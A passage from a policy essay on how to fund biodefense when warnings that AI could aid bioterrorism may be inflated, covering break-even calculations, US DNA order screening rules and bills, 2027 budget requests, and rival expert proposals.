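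The lesson to distrust scenarios also applies to AI. Each detail added to a story about an angry loner, a chatbot and a garage laboratory makes it more vivid but less likely, because one more thing has to go as described. Like Dark Winter, such a story can help people find weaknesses in their defences, but they can't use it to judge whether to expect an attack.

The failures of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida do not prove that a biological attack will stay difficult. Both groups were working with the tools and advice they had at the time, and nobody knows how many of Aum's mistakes a capable AI system would have caught. Better advice would matter less if the groups lacked practical laboratory skill or people who could work together in secret.

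## How to spend when a warning may be inflated

Governments have to set budgets before anyone settles how much AI adds to the danger of bioterrorism. Spending after 2001 shows that a program's value does not depend only on whether the threat behind it is real or exaggerated. The VaxGen contract was a poor way to prepare even for a real threat, and the newer smallpox vaccine proved useful without a smallpox attack. Doubting a warning is therefore not enough reason to reject everything people propose in response to it.

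A measure can be worth its cost whether the people giving the warning or the sceptics are right about the chance of an attack. This is true if it does enough good in years without an attack, as a hospital ward does, or if it costs so little that even a small chance of an attack justifies it.

### When a measure breaks even

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a programme costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage by a fifth. It breaks even when the yearly chance of such an attack, without the programme, is:

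$1 billion ÷ ($1,000 billion × 0.2) = 0.005, or 0.5%

If the chance is higher than that, the programme saves more than it costs on average.

At $10 million a life, $1 trillion is the value of 100,000 lives, so forecasts of epidemics that kill about that many people offer a rough comparison. The final estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's second panel was a 0.2% chance of such an epidemic in 2028, or 0.7% if a later trial showed AI helping many novices. The programme would save an average of $400 million a year at the lower figure, less than half its cost, and $1.4 billion at the higher one. Whether it is worth funding therefore depends on how much AI helps novices, which specialists disagree about.

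That dependence weakens if the programme also helps against natural disease. Suppose a natural pandemic that does the same $1 trillion of damage has a 2% chance of occurring each year. The expected loss is then $20 billion a year, so even a small reduction is valuable.

| Cut in losses from natural pandemics | Average saving per year | Yearly chance of attack needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.5% |
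| 1% | $200 million | 0.4% |
| 2.5% | $500 million | 0.25% |
| 5% | $1 billion | None |

A programme that reduces the damage from natural pandemics by 5% pays for itself even if no bioterrorist attack ever happens, so its funders do not have to decide whether to believe the warnings about AI.

The assumption that the programme cuts the chance of an attack by 20% deserves as much suspicion as any estimate of the threat. If the programme cuts it by only 2%, the chance of an attack at which a programme with no other use breaks even rises from 0.5% to 5%. BioWatch's buyers could not have done this calculation even if they had known exactly how likely an attack was, because nobody had established how well the network would detect one.

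### Sorting the proposals

The table applies the test to the main kinds of biodefense spending.

| Measure | Use if nobody attacks | Does it pay if the sceptics are right? |
|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Finds natural outbreaks early | Probably |
| Vaccine methods that scientists can adapt quickly to new diseases | Epidemics | Probably |
| Hospital capacity and training | Disasters, severe flu seasons | Probably |
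| Stockpile against a single agent | Little, unless a related disease spreads | Only if it is cheap |
| Air sensors for a few agents | Very little | Probably not |
| Screening of DNA orders | Very little | Only if it is cheap |

A working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommends in *American Biodefense* (Friedrichs, 2026) shutting down BioWatch and moving its money to a national system run by the CDC. The system would combine existing programmes that test sewage, sequence genetic material in samples, and check arriving travellers for infections.

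Broad surveillance also avoids much of BioWatch's trouble with false alarms. Natural outbreaks happen every year, and a health department wants to know about an unusual virus in the sewage whether or not it was released deliberately. But sewage tests detect a disease only after people are infected, while BioWatch is meant to give warning before anyone is ill. In an attack with anthrax, which does not usually spread between people, sewage tests would probably come too late for many victims.

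General measures cannot replace every specific one, either. A well-staffed hospital could do little to stop a smallpox epidemic without a vaccine, and the United States can store the vaccine for far less than an epidemic would cost. The test is more useful for deciding what to buy first than for ruling out single-agent stockpiles.

This test is also easy to abuse, since almost any health programme could conceivably help during an attack. As with the spending that Sell and Watson classed as serving several purposes, we cannot tell from the label alone how much good the money does. A programme passes only if someone can estimate what it achieves in an ordinary year.

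### Screening DNA orders

In the June 2026 letter that FAI helped organise, AI company leaders and others asked Congress to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines and study genes. Screening means comparing each order with a list of sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins, and checking that the customer is a genuine researcher. If something looks wrong, the company's staff investigate before they send anything.

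In 2002, scientists assembled poliovirus from DNA they had ordered, which prompted companies to begin screening DNA orders voluntarily, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The government issued guidance in 2010 but left companies free to ignore it.

In October 2023 President Joe Biden's executive order on AI told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that screened their orders. The White House published the detailed rules in April 2024, and they were due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Donald Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them within 90 days. He also wanted to extend screening to research without federal money, which *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates at 25% of US research on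 human pathogens.

The order was supposed to widen the screening rules but suspended them instead, while AI companies were warning more loudly than ever. The science office missed its deadline by 15 months. In February 2026 Transformer reported that no one in the country had to screen, and in June the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the science office to ask whether a replacement existed.

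The White House finally issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. It is stricter than the old one in several ways, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy DNA from approved suppliers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers' screening systems. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The policy also covers benchtop DNA printers, which must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

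Scientists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy but listed several gaps, according to 王's (2026) Chinese summary, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt, who helped prepare the black box for the White House briefing in 2023, pointed out that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States and only to new machines, although laboratories already own many older ones. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do its part.

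Only Congress can bind everyone else. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, joined him. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) explains that the bill would have the Commerce Department require companies to screen orders and customers. It would cover every company selling to US customers, and inspectors would audit the companies and try to trick their systems, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. House members have introduced a similar bill. Congress had passed neither by mid-November, when NTI was urging sponsors to merge them and aim for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

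In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) attribute the unusual support from both parties to a series of biosecurity incidents, national security concerns, and DNA companies' own wish for binding rules. They also warn that the industry could gain too much influence over the rules.

An American law would still leave much of the world uncovered. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. But foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply with Cotton's bill, so it could raise standards abroad.

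### Does screening pass the test?

Screening does nothing against a natural outbreak, so it is worth funding on an inflated warning only if it is cheap. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it costs $50 million a year and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion attack by 5%. It then breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1%, half of the forecasting panel's latest estimate. If it cuts the chance by only 1%, perhaps because too many suppliers remain outside the rules, it breaks even at 0.5%, which is well above the panel's estimate. Gaps in coverage therefore affect its value more than modest differences in its cost.

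Responding to a warning takes money and also delays honest researchers. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

People who disagree about AI can still agree on screening DNA orders, because an attacker may need to buy DNA no matter how she learned the method. Screening appeals less to someone like Mauroni, who doubts that many people want biological weapons. It also does little to stop an insider who, like Ivins, already has the microbe.

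### Warnings have grown, but budgets have not

After October 2001, warnings and budgets rose together. In 2026 the warnings have grown again, but the administration has asked for less money. Concern rose further in August, when Stanford scientists announced viruses they had designed with AI, although Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) added that such work still takes a huge amount of manual laboratory labour.

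For fiscal 2026 it proposed cutting biodefense funding across the government by $3.4 billion, or 11%, from about $30.3 billion, according to Friedrichs. That total covers much more than the post-2001 counts of civilian biodefense, so the two are not comparable. The next table covers a narrower group of programmes, all run by ASPR, the preparedness office of HHS. Its figures come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

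| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, which pays for late-stage development | $1,015 million | $1,050 million | $654 million | −38% |
| Project BioShield | $825 million | $850 million | $725 million | −15% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $1,000 million | $938 million | −6% |
| Pandemic influenza | $308 million | $308 million | $308 million | None |
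| Hospital preparedness grants | $240 million | $240 million | $0 | −100% |

These cuts are so far only proposals. The administration also sought to cut BARDA by 35% for 2026, but Congress gave it slightly more money instead. About $105 million of the reduction proposed for BARDA in 2027 would just move staff costs to another part of the budget. Excluding that transfer, the proposed cut is about 28%.

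Even the reduced request for BioShield is more than twice the average of $330 million a year that HHS committed in the programme's first decade, without adjusting for inflation.

The choice of what to cut is harder to defend than the total. Hospital grants are useful in a hurricane, a flu pandemic or an attack, but the request would abolish them while keeping 85% of BioShield, whose medicines mostly have one purpose. It would also end the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers and costs $6 million a year. Friedrichs adds that HHS has stopped funding research on mRNA, the method behind several COVID-19 vaccines, which is valuable because scientists can adapt it quickly to a new disease. The request does add $317 million to a budget line for producing essential medicines and their ingredients in the United States, which would help in many kinds of emergency, including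 an attack.

The most likely reason for the contrast with 2001 is that an attack had just killed five people then, and nothing similar has happened this time. The warnings of the 1990s had not produced a surge by themselves. If budgets follow attacks more closely than warnings, the next attack could bring another surge in spending, and officials could again sign contracts before working out what they need. Deciding now what they would buy and testing whether it works would reduce that risk, and would cost little even if the attack never came.

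### Private money

Investors and philanthropists have put some money into the field. Valthos, a start-up that makes biodefense software, has raised $30 million. Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments for possible bioterrorism threats, has raised $15 million, and Aclid, which screens DNA orders, has raised $4 million. The total is less than 6% of BioShield's budget for 2026. The government is the main customer for much of what these companies hope to sell, which is the problem BioShield was created to solve. Private investment is therefore more likely to follow public spending than to replace it.

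Philanthropists do not need a customer, so they can pay for work that no company would. The philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio focuses on the DNA supply. By 2030, it wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants legitimate customers to get DNA cheaply and easily. The supplier targets are specific enough to check, unlike the goals for BioWatch.

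### Layers of defence and the sceptics' alternative

Many people who take the warnings seriously want several imperfect defences, so that one may catch what another misses. The biosecurity specialist Steph Guerra proposes such a system in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026). She would make DNA screening compulsory and limit access to the virus data used to train biological AI models. She would add an early warning system for new diseases, better methods for tracing an engineered virus to its source, and a faster response to outbreaks anywhere in the world. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises a longer programme in much the same way.

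Guerra acknowledges that AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect people, and that the Stanford work required elite scientists with excellent equipment. She wants to build the defences before that changes.

Some of Guerra's layers depend more than others on her warning being right. Early warning and rapid response would save lives in natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if AI never helps a terrorist. Limits on data help only against deliberate misuse, and Guerra says they could slow research that saves lives, so they need stronger evidence of danger than the other layers do. There is little evidence for her hope that a fast response would deter attackers, but a fast response is useful even if it doesn't.

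Ben Ouagrham-Gormley bases her recommendations in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* on the difficulty of building a weapon. One is to expand American help for countries whose export controls are weak or absent. Export controls force a secret weapons programme to collect equipment from whatever sources it can find, and the pieces may not work together. Its scientists then have to do more experiments, which takes time and exposes what they do not know.

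She would also add on-site inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. Inspectors could be useful even if they found no weapon. She writes that the mere prospect of a visit by inspectors or the police could make the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo programmes stop work, move equipment or destroy documents and stocks. Such interruptions are especially damaging in biology because microbes are sensitive to changes in their surroundings.

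These measures are aimed at states and organised groups, which take years and need a lot of equipment. They would do less to stop one trained person in a well-stocked laboratory. Like DNA screening, they have little use against natural disease, so the case for them also rests on low cost. Her reasoning about export controls seems to support DNA screening too, since both make materials harder to get and neither depends on predicting what AI will do.

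The two programmes conflict most over timing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants the National Academies or NIH to observe scientists using AI in real experiments before anyone writes rules for it. Guerra worries that proof of the danger might not come until there is an attack.

The earlier break-even example shows what better evidence could be worth. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.7%. The $1 billion programme would lose $600 million a year in the first case and gain $400 million in the second, so a government that bought it without knowing which figure was true would lose an average of $100 million a year. A government that learned the true figure first would buy the programme only in the second case, and would gain an average of $200 million a year. Real studies give much less certain answers, but they also cost far less than $200 million a year.

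Delay is also risky, because vaccines and surveillance systems take years to build and the AI models in a study may be out of date before it appears. That is a reason to start now on measures that would be worth having even if the warning is inflated, and to hold off on more specialised measures while the studies are run. Several specialists who disagree about AI would start with the first kind. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that most of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Gronvall supports DNA screening but also wants more spent on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for the next pandemic, whether natural or man-made.
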